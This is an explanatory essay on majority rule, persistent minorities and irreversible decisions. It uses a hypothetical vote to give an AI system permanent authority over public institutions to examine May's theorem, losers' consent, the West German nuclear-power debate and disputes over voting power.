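# Persistent minorities and irreversible AI decisions under majority rule

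## Majority votes, permanent losers and AI decisions that last

Under majority rule, the option that more than half of voters support wins, and each vote counts the same. Parliaments, committees and referendums mostly work this way, and people on the losing side usually accept the result, partly because they expect to win on another day. A persistent minority, a stable group that loses the vote on most or all of the questions that matter to it, has little reason to expect this. Winning a later vote also doesn't help if the decision is irreversible, meaning that no later decision can undo its effects without unacceptable sacrifices. A majority could then permanently override a minority's values. Some decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) may be irreversible. The clearest example is a handover, in which people give AI systems lasting authority over decisions that people now make.

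### The complaint that nobody voted

So far the public argument has mostly been about the absence of any vote. In November 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. CBS News' write-up, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, quotes him as saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, but omits what prompted the remark. Townhall, a conservative American site, reports that the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, told him "Nobody has voted on this" and that Amodei agreed. Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

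A social-media post repeated the exchange a year later, on 29 November 2026, and Townhall responded as though the interview were new. Earlier that month, Garrison Lovely had made the same complaint at Obsolete: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He was reacting to a news report that many people inside Anthropic want humanity to give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Amodei denied holding this view. In a reply reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and asked for AI to answer to legitimate democratic processes. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also opposed a "handover" of society to AI that month, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

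There is a little evidence for Lovely's guess about how a vote might go. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This result comes from one question put to one electorate, and people who oppose companies building it might not oppose a government doing so.

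Townhall's article argues against holding the vote at all. It says that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would soon stop advancing. It adds that voters cannot see the future and that the market already punishes executives who bet badly. But the article also grants that democracy is good for something other than right answers, because it lets people consent to the power that governs them and "remove it when it fails". This concession is useful because a vote on a permanent arrangement would secure the consent of only one side, only once, and nobody could remove the arrangement afterwards.

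Lovely and Amodei both want some democratic process. Lovely mentions a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of the Brexit vote. Amodei spoke of "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments in a September 2026 CBS interview that Lovely transcribes in part. Suppose one of these proposals is adopted and a vote takes place. What would it settle if the losers had also lost every earlier vote and nobody could ever reopen the question?

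### What May's theorem establishes

Majority rule has a strong formal defence. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that when a group chooses between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four modest-looking conditions.

The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. Each voter enters as +1 for one option or −1 for the other. A decision rule takes the whole list of votes and returns a result: +1, −1, or 0 for a tie. Majority rule adds up the votes and returns the sign of the sum. May's conditions are these:

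- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, however divided the voters are.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap their votes, the result stays the same, so it cannot matter who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so the rule favours neither option in advance.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away, that option does not do worse, and if there was a tie, it now wins.

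May's original version differs slightly. According to Hansen's slides *Kenneth O. May* (2009), it also lets voters be indifferent, which counts as 0, and its first condition is that the rule be "decisive", meaning it returns exactly one result each time.

Suppose a hundred people vote yes or no and none abstains. Anonymity means that only the number of yes votes can affect the result. If the vote is 50 to 50 and every voter switches sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality requires that reversing every vote also reverses the result, and only a tie is unchanged when reversed, so 50 to 50 must be a tie. If one no voter then switches to yes, positive responsiveness breaks the tie, so 51 yes votes win, and so does any larger number. By neutrality, 49 or fewer yes votes lose. Majority rule is therefore the only rule that meets these conditions.

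The theorem also implies that a designer who wants to protect a minority within a single two-way vote has to give up one of May's conditions, and the designer should be able to name which one. A rule that gives some people heavier votes breaches anonymity. A supermajority rule, which requires a share above one half, such as two thirds, for a proposal to pass, breaches neutrality when the other option wins by default. Breaching neutrality can be justified, according to the encyclopedia, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

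### What the theorem leaves out

A decision rule in this technical sense applies to a fixed set of voters and a fixed question, without taking earlier votes into account. Suppose a hundred people hold ten votes, and each goes 60 to 40. If the 40 losers were chosen at random each time, any given person would have about a 1 in 9,500 chance of losing all ten votes (0.4 to the tenth power). If the same 40 people lose each time, they all lose all ten votes. May's conditions hold for each vote in both cases. The anonymity condition also rules out the obvious correction of giving extra weight to people who have lost before, because that would require identifying them.

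A majority vote also leaves out how much each voter has at stake. A yes from someone who would hardly notice the outcome counts as +1 and a no from someone whose way of life depends on it counts as −1, so the two cancel. One reason to leave stakes out is that anyone can check a count of votes, while a voter's claim to care enormously is hard to check. But this is a reason of convenience, and it becomes weaker the more unequal the stakes are and the longer the losers have to live with the result.

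Another defence of majority rule depends on how reliable voters are. In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet showed that if voters judge a matter of fact independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is usually wrong, which is more or less what Townhall's article claims about voters and technology.

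This helps with the factual part of an AI decision, such as whether a given system is safe, and the encyclopedia uses the safety of a technology as one of its examples. It helps much less when two groups vote as blocs, because sixty people who follow one shared opinion contribute something closer to one judgement than to sixty. It does not apply where the groups want different things. If a decision would be good for one group and bad for the other, both can judge their own interests perfectly and still vote on opposite sides, so the result shows only which group is larger.

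### Equal votes and an equal say

Votes are equal when each person has one vote and every vote counts the same. Political equality is the wider ideal that citizens have an equal say in the decisions that bind them all. Equal votes are a natural but incomplete reading of that ideal, because a person can have an equal vote and still have very little say.

This can happen when somebody else writes the question. Lovely's example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, convened around 1,000 Americans to revise the constitution of Anthropic's AI model Claude, the document meant to give the model its values. He objects that the companies decide whether and how to use such input, and that they ask people how they would adjust the machine, never whether it should exist. His objection would stand even if the participants had had equal votes on every line.

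A voter can also lack influence by belonging to a bloc that always loses. If 60 of 100 voters always vote together, the other 40 could stay home for every ballot without changing any result.

Someone who thinks equal votes are enough has a decent reply to this. In a 60 to 40 vote, no single member of the larger group decides the result either, since ten of them would have to switch to produce a tie. The 40 had the same chance as anybody to argue their case, and failing to persuade people is different from having no voice. The reply seems largely right for ordinary votes, but it depends on there being another vote, and on the possibility that some of the 60 will change their minds in time to make a difference.

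### The charter

An invented numerical example makes it easier to compare procedures. A society has 100 adults, 60 in a stable group A and 40 in a stable group B. On the questions that matter to B, A almost always votes the other way. The society votes on a charter that would give an AI system lasting authority over public institutions and could never be amended. Compared with having no charter, each A member would gain 10 and each B member would lose 20. These figures include all the charter's present and future effects on each person. All 100 people vote according to them.

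| Group | Members | Vote | Value to each member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Yes | +10 | +600 |
| B | 40 | No | −20 | −800 |
| Whole society | 100 | Passes, 60 to 40 | | −200 |

The charter passes comfortably, but the society as a whole is 200 worse off. With groups of this size, majority rule gives the same answer as adding up gains and losses only if each B member loses less than 15, because 40 losses of 15 equal A's gain of 600. A one-year tax could have the same figures, so the problem isn't specific to AI or to permanent decisions. But B could campaign against the tax the following year and perhaps win over eleven A members, enough to repeal it. Neither B nor A members who come to regret their vote can undo the charter.

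Nobody has proposed a document quite like this, and Amodei's reply reads as a flat rejection of one, but the document simplifies a real dispute. The blogger thezvi argues that the AI companies have no better worked-out plan than letting AI systems take charge, even though most of their leaders know how unwelcome that is. A handover might also happen without any charter. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, observes that organisations converge on giving more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goal. The single ballot is a simplification that leaves only the voting procedure to vary.

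### Adding up gains and losses

The total of −200 rests on the assumption that one person's gain of 10 and another's loss of 20 are amounts of the same thing, which an observer can add. Many economists have rejected this. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford entry traces his view to the neoclassical economics of Vilfredo Pareto, Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson. On this view, the only facts in the example are that 60 people prefer the charter and 40 prefer to do without it.

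Amartya Sen drew the opposite lesson from Arrow's results. He argued that rankings alone provide too little information for good social choices, and that anyone ranking outcomes by how good they are for a society may need comparable measures of welfare, or information about what people are able to do and be. The encyclopedia softens this disagreement by pointing out that restricting the inputs to rankings is easier to defend in a voting method than in a method for evaluating outcomes. The charter example uses both kinds of method, since the ballot needs no comparisons between people but the sum of −200 used to evaluate the ballot does.

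Someone can also accept the comparison but reject the addition. A person who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off will object to the charter without adding anything up, and would still object if B's loss were 12 each and the total were positive. Someone who rejects all comparisons can still see that B loses this vote, as it loses most others, and cannot reopen the question. So the example supports two separate complaints, and only the one about the total depends on addition.

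### The remedies

*On the Robustness of Majority Rule* quotes the political theorist Robert Dahl, who distinguished a weak sense of majority rule, in which a law needs majority support to pass, from a strong sense, in which majority support is also enough. B does not object to the weak sense.

Several remedies still require a proposal to win a majority but no longer treat a majority as enough, at least for permanent decisions. They include supermajority thresholds, vetoes for minority groups, and rights that courts enforce against the majority. How much they protect minorities depends on what happens if no proposal passes. Other voting methods let a minority win some decisions. Dividing resources and jurisdictions removes part of the question from the common vote, while compensation leaves the vote unchanged but requires the winners to pay the losers.

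## Why losing a vote is usually acceptable, and what a permanent decision changes

Group B would probably find it easier to accept losing a vote on a one-year tax than losing the vote on the charter. Political scientists call the willingness to accept a lost vote and keep to the rules "losers' consent". Anderson and co-authors divided it into three parts in a 2005 book. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as accepting the result, recognising the winners' right to carry out their policies, and obeying those policies. The usual explanation for this consent is that defeat is temporary.

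### Why temporary defeat is tolerable

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen defended majority rule in the 1920s, when many writers thought parliamentary democracy had failed. According to Lagerspetz, in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*, Kelsen's better argument starts from freedom. Kelsen defined people as politically free when the law matches what they want. Because people disagree, a society cannot make everyone free in this sense, but it can limit how many people live under laws they oppose. When a majority decides, fewer than half the voters do. If a change needs 75 percent, nearly 75 percent of voters can want it and still not get it.

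Lagerspetz connects this to a 1969 result by the political scientist Douglas Rae. Suppose five people vote yes or no, which gives 32 possible patterns of votes. If three votes are enough to pass a proposal, each voter gets the outcome she wants in 22 of the 32 patterns. If the rule requires four votes, she gets it in 20, and if it requires all five, in 17. So someone who knows nothing about future questions or allies should choose majority rule. But Rae's count treats all 32 patterns as equally likely. Where the same people always vote together, most of the patterns never occur, and a member of B cannot use the count to estimate her chances.

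Kelsen also derived a limit on majorities from majority rule itself. A law is legitimate because a majority supports it, and only for as long as a majority does. Nobody can find out whether a majority still supports a law unless opponents are free to challenge it, and a challenge is pointless if no vote can change the law. Kelsen concluded that a majority cannot legitimately set up a dictatorship, even a popular one. The charter fails this test too, because the 60 votes for it show what people want on the day of the ballot, and nobody could act on a later change of mind.

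Lagerspetz finds a weakness in one of Kelsen's grounds for this limit. Kelsen thought laws should stay open to change because people make mistakes: "What is right today may be wrong tomorrow". But if the possibility of error makes every rule open to change, then the rule that laws must stay open to change can itself be changed. Lagerspetz repairs the argument with Rae's result. Majority rule gives people who know nothing about their future allies the best chance of living under laws they agree with, whereas a dictator picked at random would agree with any one of them on a yes-or-no question only half the time. A constitution that stops majorities from abolishing majority rule protects that chance. This allows one kind of permanent rule, which keeps later votes possible. The charter's supporters could not use this exception, because the charter takes later votes away.

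Kelsen asked when losers ought to obey, while the political scientist Adam Przeworski asked when they will. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he described democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and argued that the losers comply when they expect to do better by competing again than by overturning the result. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, quotes the book's often-cited claim that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively".

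### The loser's calculation

A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to a group in each period, for example between one election and the next, and that losing is worth 0. Let p be the group's chance of winning in each later period. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a gain one period from now is worth compared with the same gain today. If d is 0.9, a win next period is worth 0.9 now, and a win in the period after that is worth 0.81. Accepting today's defeat and continuing to compete is then worth:

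p × (d + d² + d³ + …) = dp / (1 − d)

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.4, accepting defeat is worth 0.36 / 0.1, or 3.6. Suppose that resisting, through a boycott, secession or a coup, is worth 2 to the group after allowing for the losses involved and the risk of failure. The group then does better by accepting defeat. If it has no chance of winning later votes, p is 0 and accepting is worth 0. If the decision is permanent, there are no later periods in which to win, so accepting is also worth 0, even if the group is nearly half the population.

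| Situation, with d = 0.9 | Value of accepting | Better choice if resisting brings 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group wins 40 percent of later votes | 3.6 | Accept |
| Group wins 10 percent of later votes | 0.9 | Resist |
| 40 percent, but nobody can reopen the question for five periods | 2.1 | Accept |
| 40 percent, but nobody can reopen the question for six periods | 1.9 | Resist |
| Group never wins | 0 | Resist |
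| Decision is permanent | 0 | Resist |

With the numbers in the table, accepting a loss is worthwhile only if the group wins at least 22 percent of later votes, so acceptance can be a bad choice even for a group that still has some chance of winning. A long but temporary lock-in can also make accepting a loss a bad choice.

Permanence also makes the vote worth more to both sides. In an ordinary vote, the difference between winning and losing is 1, because the later periods are the same either way. In a permanent vote, the winner gets 1 now and in every later period, which adds up to 10 when d is 0.9, and the loser gets nothing, so both sides have ten times as much reason to fight over it. The gain from resisting would probably also be more than 2, since overturning a permanent defeat is worth more than overturning a temporary one. The calculation therefore probably understates how much a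 permanent decision weakens the case for accepting it.

In another respect it overstates the problem, because one permanent decision seldom ends all politics. A group that loses for good on one question can still win votes on schools or taxes. If the permanent question makes up less than about 44 percent of what the group cares about, its remaining chances are still worth more than 2, and it should still accept. But the charter covers all public institutions, which leaves B little else to win. In *Reversibility*, an essay about American democracy, Levin adds that a defeat must also be survivable, meaning it doesn't destroy the losers or what matters most to them. A permanent decision about something minor easily meets that condition.

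The calculation predicts behaviour but cannot show that it is justified. A group too weak to resist will put up with any defeat, even a permanent one, because it gains nothing by resisting. So a designer who sees no unrest after a vote can't conclude that the losers had good reason to accept the result.

### How losers react to elections

Most research on losers' consent has compared how satisfied winners and losers are with the way democracy works. Winners are consistently more satisfied. Tomic and colleagues report that some studies, including the 2005 book by Anderson and co-authors, also found a gap in support for democracy in general. But they doubt that dissatisfaction is a good measure of missing consent, since a person can be disappointed with a result and still think the winners have a right to govern.

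They therefore used survey data from 35 elections in 30 countries to study two other attitudes: whether the will of the majority should come before the rights of minorities, and whether a strong leader may bend the rules. They also used two surveys that were already under way when political events turned some respondents into winners or losers, and compared people interviewed before and after the news. The events were an unexpected coalition after New Zealand's 2017 election and Gabriel Boric's victory in Chile's 2021 presidential run-off. Winning or losing had a notable effect on satisfaction with democracy, especially where supporters of rival parties strongly disliked one another. It had only a small effect on the other two attitudes, and mutual dislike did not make that effect larger.

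This suggests that losing an election does not usually turn people against the rules. The findings of Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, are less reassuring. They surveyed 5,370 German adults in March 2024 and showed each one five invented but plausible outcomes of a federal election, with the seats in parliament, the governing coalition and the chancellor's party. Respondents rated how acceptable each outcome was from 0 to 10, and anyone who gave a rating below 5 also rated how likely they were to join a protest against it. They rated 55 percent of outcomes below the midpoint for acceptability. For 23 percent of outcomes, they rated their likelihood of protesting above the midpoint.

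The reactions depended heavily on which party was in power. Green supporters rated acceptability at 5.52 on average when the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was not in government and 2.46 when it was. Their average likelihood of protesting rose from 1.39 to 4.95. AfD supporters reacted much less to having the Greens in government; their average acceptability rating fell from 5.02 to 4.42. Features such as the number of governing parties made little or no difference.

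It is hard to know how much of this is refusal to consent, because someone may call a government unacceptable out of dislike and still obey its laws. The Green supporters may also have feared that an AfD government would be difficult to remove, which would fit the loser's calculation, but the researchers did not ask for reasons. Both the German and the comparative study looked at elections that are held regularly, so neither tested how people respond to a defeat that no later vote could reverse.

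### The West German argument about nuclear power

The objection that majority rule is not enough for irreversible decisions became prominent in West Germany, where elected governments built nuclear power stations in the 1970s and early 1980s despite large protests. In 1984 the political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe edited a book whose title translates as "At the limits of majority democracy". Zürn (2013) notes in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“* that they discussed those limits mainly in connection with irreversible decisions.

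Radioactive waste became the standard example. Andrae quotes Offe's remark that the waste will determine the living conditions of future generations for thousands of years, literally as a fact of nature. Offe put decisions about weapons and the military in the same category. With its premises spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A majority may bind a minority because the minority can later become the majority and decide differently.
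2. This possibility is worth something only if the later majority can change the situation as well as the law.
3. Nuclear power produces waste that somebody must store safely for around ten thousand years, whatever anyone votes for later.
4. A later majority can close the power stations, but it cannot return to the position that voters were in before they were built.
5. A majority vote is therefore not enough to make the decision binding on those who opposed it.

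The problem is worse for future generations, who will have to live with the waste but had no vote. Offe doubted that today's voters would look after them. People can expect to meet their great-grandchildren at most, he wrote, so they have no reason to fear reproach from anyone born later.

Premise 1 is the weak point because it treats the chance of a later victory as the only reason for losers to accept a result. Premise 3 is much harder to dispute, but it establishes only how long the waste lasts, not how much harm it does. Andrae supports premise 4 by arguing that staying out of nuclear power preserves more options, since a country without it can adopt it later, while a country that has adopted it cannot undo the waste. This comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the practical alternative to a nuclear power station was often a coal-fired one, whose carbon dioxide also stays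 in the atmosphere for a very long time.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which procedure should replace a simple majority vote. According to Chaloupek's (2004) review of Offe's collected essays, *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe rejected scaling democracy's ambitions back to party competition and peaceful changes of government. He wanted to keep majority rule but modify it, for example through federal procedures, decentralisation and more proportional representation. He also suggested extending it, so that people could vote on when to hold a vote or whether to settle a question by voting at all. Chaloupek finds these extensions vague and unconvincing.

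Bangert (2020), in *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, applies the same reasoning to environmental policy. People who want stricter protection hear that they may win a majority one day, but by then the damage may have removed some of the options they hoped to choose. Bangert worries that this will make authoritarian ideas more attractive, particularly to the young. He rejects the idea of a benevolent environmental dictator because nobody knows enough about the future to be trusted with that much power. Instead, he proposes making the ability to revise a decision and compensate for its effects a condition of acting. If it were just another consideration, participants could vote it away.

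### Decisions that are only partly irreversible

One reply to the argument about nuclear power is that no decision is completely reversible, so if irreversibility were enough to disqualify majority rule, there would be hardly anything left to vote on. Repealing a tax doesn't give people back the year in which they paid it, and a peace treaty doesn't bring back people killed in the war. Andrae lists many decisions that later governments found very expensive to undo, including currency reforms and changes from central planning to a market economy.

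Andrae responds by distinguishing two kinds of irreversibility. A decision is strictly irreversible if nobody can undo its consequences at any price, as with nuclear waste. It is irreversible in practice if undoing it is possible but so costly that a society won't do it. He also points out that reversing a decision does not require restoring exactly what existed before. His example is Stuttgart's historic railway station, the subject of a bitter dispute over a rebuilding project. Nobody can bring back a demolished building, but a faithful reconstruction may be worth almost as much to the people who use it.

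So reversibility is a matter of degree, and the loser's calculation can account for this. Suppose a group with p = 0.4 and d = 0.9 could recover 60 percent of its loss by winning later. Accepting defeat would then be worth about 2.2, more than the 2 it could gain by resisting. If it could recover only half, accepting would be worth 1.8, less than resisting. The reply therefore shows that majority rule does not fail whenever a decision leaves a permanent trace. But it does not justify accepting decisions like the charter, from which a later majority could recover nothing.

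### Accepting a result because the procedure was fair

People may also accept a defeat because they think the procedure was fair, whatever their chances next time. The best evidence for this comes from citizens' assemblies. In *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues studied about 100 residents of Longueuil, a suburb of Montreal, who spent a weekend in June 2023 discussing four possible changes to local elections. For each change, they heard an expert explain both sides, talked in small groups, met as a full group and then voted by secret ballot. They backed internet voting, letting permanent residents vote, and holding local and provincial elections on the same day, but rejected compulsory voting.

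Of the 101 people who completed the final survey, 42 had never lost a vote, 38 had lost once, 14 twice and 7 three times. How often people lost had zero correlation with how satisfied they were with the conduct of the assembly. Two people said they were dissatisfied, and both had lost one vote. Results were similar in earlier assemblies on electoral reform in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, where over 80 percent of people on the losing side were satisfied with the assembly's decision.

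These findings are encouraging, but they concern easy cases. The Longueuil assembly had no power to change anything, and its subjects were not very contentious. The participants had volunteered and were more interested in politics than most Quebecers. Nobody lost all four votes, and only seven people lost three. Being satisfied with how somebody ran a meeting is also very different from accepting a decision that will govern the rest of one's life.

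Still, a later chance to win does not seem to be the only thing that can make a defeat acceptable. If two heirs toss a coin for a house they cannot share, the loser has good reason to accept the result even though there will be no second toss, because both had an equal chance beforehand. Premise 1 of the nuclear argument is therefore too strong. A majority vote on a permanent question can be fair in a similar way if alliances shift and nobody knows in advance who will be in the minority.

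B's members had no such chance, because even before the charter vote they could expect to lose it. A fair procedure can justify some permanent decisions and some repeated defeats, but the justification is much weaker when the same group faces both.

Kelsen's answer for groups like B was compromise. He thought a minority in parliament influences the outcome through debate and bargaining, so that laws end up somewhere between what the two sides want. To make this more likely, he favoured proportional representation and elected members who are free to negotiate without instructions from their voters. Lagerspetz points out that rules can bring the parties together but cannot make the majority concede anything. A majority may make concessions on an ordinary law because it expects to need the minority's help later. A majority about to pass a permanent charter has no such reason, so any concession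 would have to be in the charter before the vote.

### Revising a law and reversing its effects

Defenders of the nuclear decisions could also argue that later voters had lost nothing, since parliament could repeal the laws at any time. Parliament did have that power, and the opponents of nuclear power eventually won when Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023. Andrae quotes Hofmann, who held that revisability can reasonably mean only that people keep the chance to change course later. By that standard, the decision to build nuclear power stations was an ordinary majority decision.

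Andrae argues that being able to revise a law does not guarantee being able to reverse its consequences, or vice versa. This affects Kelsen's argument because his test is whether voters can revoke a decision. A law that voters can repeal passes the test even if its effects last for ten thousand years. But revocability was valuable because it let people go on living under arrangements that most of them supported. If the unwanted arrangements remain after repeal, voters have lost most of the benefit of being able to revoke the law. This weakens the argument, which someone could draw from Kelsen, that majorities may do permanent things as long as they leave the law open to change.

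For a losing group, a decision's effects matter more than its legal text. Repealing the laws on nuclear power at least stopped the production of more waste, so opponents got part of what they wanted. If the charter allowed amendment by a simple majority, it would pass Kelsen's test as he stated it. But if, after several decades, people no longer knew how to run the institutions without the AI system, repealing the charter would change very little. So an amendment clause would not be enough to make the charter an ordinary decision. Its designers would also have to show that people could still take the work back from the AI system.

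## How to tell whether a minority is persistent

The loser's calculation depended on p, a group's chance of winning later votes. The charter example assumes that B's chance is close to zero, but a real designer has to estimate it from a voting record. A group may lose often, or it may win many votes but lose the few it cares about most. It may also lose because a stable social division, such as language, religion or race, puts the same people in the majority each time. These patterns don't always occur together. A party with unusual views can lose nearly every vote without a social division causing its defeats, and a language minority can win votes on road repairs for years while losing every vote about schools.

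### Economizers and aesthetes

*Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) retells an illustration that the political philosopher Peter Jones gave in 1983. Three-quarters of a society are "economizers", who want whatever is cheapest, and the other quarter are "aesthetes", who will pay more for beauty and a clean environment. The society regularly has to choose between the two values when it decides on pollution controls, street cleaning or tree planting. If there are four such decisions, the economizers win all four.

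Saunders thinks this is hardly fair, but he also rejects having the two groups take turns or toss a coin each time. Under either method, the aesthetes could expect to win two decisions out of four, which is too many for a quarter of the population. He concludes that fairness calls for a proportional share, about one decision in four, which he would approximate by drawing one ballot at random to settle each question.

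The four defeats are weak evidence by themselves, since a voter with even odds would lose four votes in a row about once in 16 times. The example is persuasive because Jones stipulates that the two groups want different things on every question of this kind.

Saunders also distinguishes getting one's way from having influence. A group that is always outnumbered by a fixed bloc will sometimes get what it wants because the bloc wants it too, but the group's votes never affect the result. A designer who counts only wins could therefore miss a group that has no influence.

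### A limit to democratic authority

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, counts a group as a persistent minority if it is reasonably large and "never or almost never gets its way" when people vote. He says this usually happens in a society of separate groups with few preferences in common, where one group can win every vote without compromising. He argues that a persistent minority has less reason to obey the majority's decisions.

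A minority can be persistent even when the majority means well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, which Christiano co-wrote, distinguishes the problem of persistent minorities from majority tyranny. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well, but the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. The entry's main example is indigenous peoples living within developed societies. In the charter example, A's members could honestly believe that the AI system would be good for B.

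Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree about justice, so a society cannot prove to all its members that it treats them as equals by pointing to the justice of its laws.
2. It can do so by giving everyone an equal say in making the laws. This is why a democratic decision binds the people who voted against it.
3. A group that never gets its way has no effective means of influencing the law. It cannot correct other people's biases or help to shape a society in which its members feel at home.
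4. Everyone can see that the society is not treating this group as equals, so the reason for obeying the majority fails, at least for that group.

On this view, the majority loses its claim to obedience, so nothing is left to weigh against the harm to the minority. Christiano doesn't conclude that a court or other unelected body should decide instead, because someone would first have to show that it would treat people as equals more reliably. He thinks the evidence on basic rights generally favours strong democracies over authoritarian states.

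The philosopher C. L. Ten worried that this amounts to judging democracy by its results. Christiano replied that he requires only that every significant group have some minimum of input, which allows many results, including seriously unjust ones. But he does not say how little input is too little. Su (2019) objects in *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* that such theories have no objective way of determining when a minority's results are bad enough to undermine a fair procedure. Winning one vote in ten might count as "almost never" for some questions and not for others.

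### Whether a member of the majority has more power

A strict defender of majority rule would say that the aesthetes are unlucky in their fellow citizens but have as much power as anyone else. The standard measure of voting power supports this. It is the probability that a voter's ballot would decide the result if everyone else voted independently and at random. When votes count equally, this probability is the same for everybody because it doesn't depend on how people actually vote.

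The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks this overlooks an advantage of belonging to the majority. His summary *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* gives the example of two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Both help to cause the death, although either shot alone would have killed him. A vote can likewise help to cause a result without being decisive, so Abizadeh gives some credit to every ballot on the winning side. In a vote among five people, a winning ballot scores 1 if it is one of three, 3/4 if it is one of four and 3/5 if it is one of five, while a losing ballot scores 0. A voter's power is her expected score.

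People who can count on others to share their preferences will usually be on the winning side. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh (2021) calls this advantage the power of numbers and concludes that equal votes leave members of persistent minorities with less power as individuals. Political equality may then require unequal procedures, such as federalism.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, accept partial credit for the sake of argument and still find almost no difference between individuals. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who vote again and again on whether to maintain white supremacy. Every white voter always votes yes, and every black voter always votes no. To measure one person's power, they change that person's vote and leave all the others as they are:

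| Voter | If this person votes yes | If this person votes no |
|---|---|---|
| One white voter | Wins along with 2,000,000 others | Loses, score 0 |
| One black voter | Wins along with 2,000,001 others | Loses, score 0 |

The only difference is one extra person on a winning side of about two million, so the scores are almost identical. A white voter who changed his mind would lose just as a black voter does.

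Abizadeh gets a large difference only if most of the other white voters would also have voted no if one had. The fact that they always vote alike doesn't establish this. Ingham and Kolodny compare the voters to two newspapers that always report the same scandals. If one dropped a story, the other would still print it.

Someone could reply that white voters vote alike because the same social conditions shaped them, so this voter would have voted no only if those conditions had been different, and then the others would have voted no too. Philosophers call this a "backtracking" counterfactual, because it imagines a different past to explain a different choice. Ingham and Kolodny reject this reasoning with the example of a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody does. Perhaps a worker would have voted for the union only if the boss had never made the threat, in which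 case everyone would have voted for it and it would have passed. But it would be a cruel joke to tell her that she therefore has the power, together with the others, to bring in a union. Even someone who accepts backtracking could imagine a smaller change, in which one white voter changes his mind because of conversations with a colleague while the rest vote as before.

With less predictable voters, the person who usually loses can even have more power than the person who usually wins. In another example of theirs, voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 vote together, sometimes with voter 1 and sometimes against her. Say they side with her 30 percent of the time, so that she loses 70 percent of votes and voter 5 loses only 30 percent. In a vote where voter 1 favours the proposal, Abizadeh's scoring gives these expected scores:

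| Voter | Loses | Score for voting yes | Score for voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 70 percent of votes | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Voter 5 | 30 percent of votes | 0.225 | 0.525 |

Voter 1 does better whichever way she votes, because whenever voters 2 and 3 side with her, the other voters are evenly split and her ballot decides the result. The same holds whenever voters 2 and 3 side with her more than 3 times in 23. So power in Abizadeh's sense, measured without imagining a different past, can't be what persistent minorities lack.

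The argument seems right about individuals on the day of a vote. Abizadeh is still right that people in a large, like-minded group can expect to keep getting laws they like even as the group's wishes change, but many writers would call that good luck rather than power.

The dispute also affects which groups qualify for protection. Abizadeh does not want to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks just because few people agree with them, so he defines a persistent minority by its members' position in society, such as their language, race, class or region. Ingham and Kolodny reply that his reasoning would apply equally to a Bolshevik bloc that everyone else always votes against. The disagreement matters for AI because the losers of a vote about AI may have nothing in common except their opinion of it.

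### What each diagnosis implies for remedies

If individual power is not the problem, Ingham and Kolodny suggest three other explanations, without choosing between them: the minority's preferences go unsatisfied in vote after vote, the resulting policies are oppressive, or the majority as a group has more power than the minority as a group, even though their members are equals as individuals. Su's explanation is that persistent minorities lack a voice in public discussion. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

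| What is wrong | What a remedy has to change | Do Jones's aesthetes have a complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfied preferences | How often the group wins | Yes, they should win about one decision in four |
| Oppressive results | What a majority may decide | Probably not, since cheap street cleaning isn't oppression |
| Inequality between groups | The group's power as a body, perhaps through a veto or its own jurisdiction | Only if this inequality matters without a history of injustice |
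| Less power for each member | The weight of votes, or who votes on what | Only if they also hold a distinct position in society |
| No voice in discussion | How the majority has to listen and give reasons | Only if the economizers ignore their arguments |

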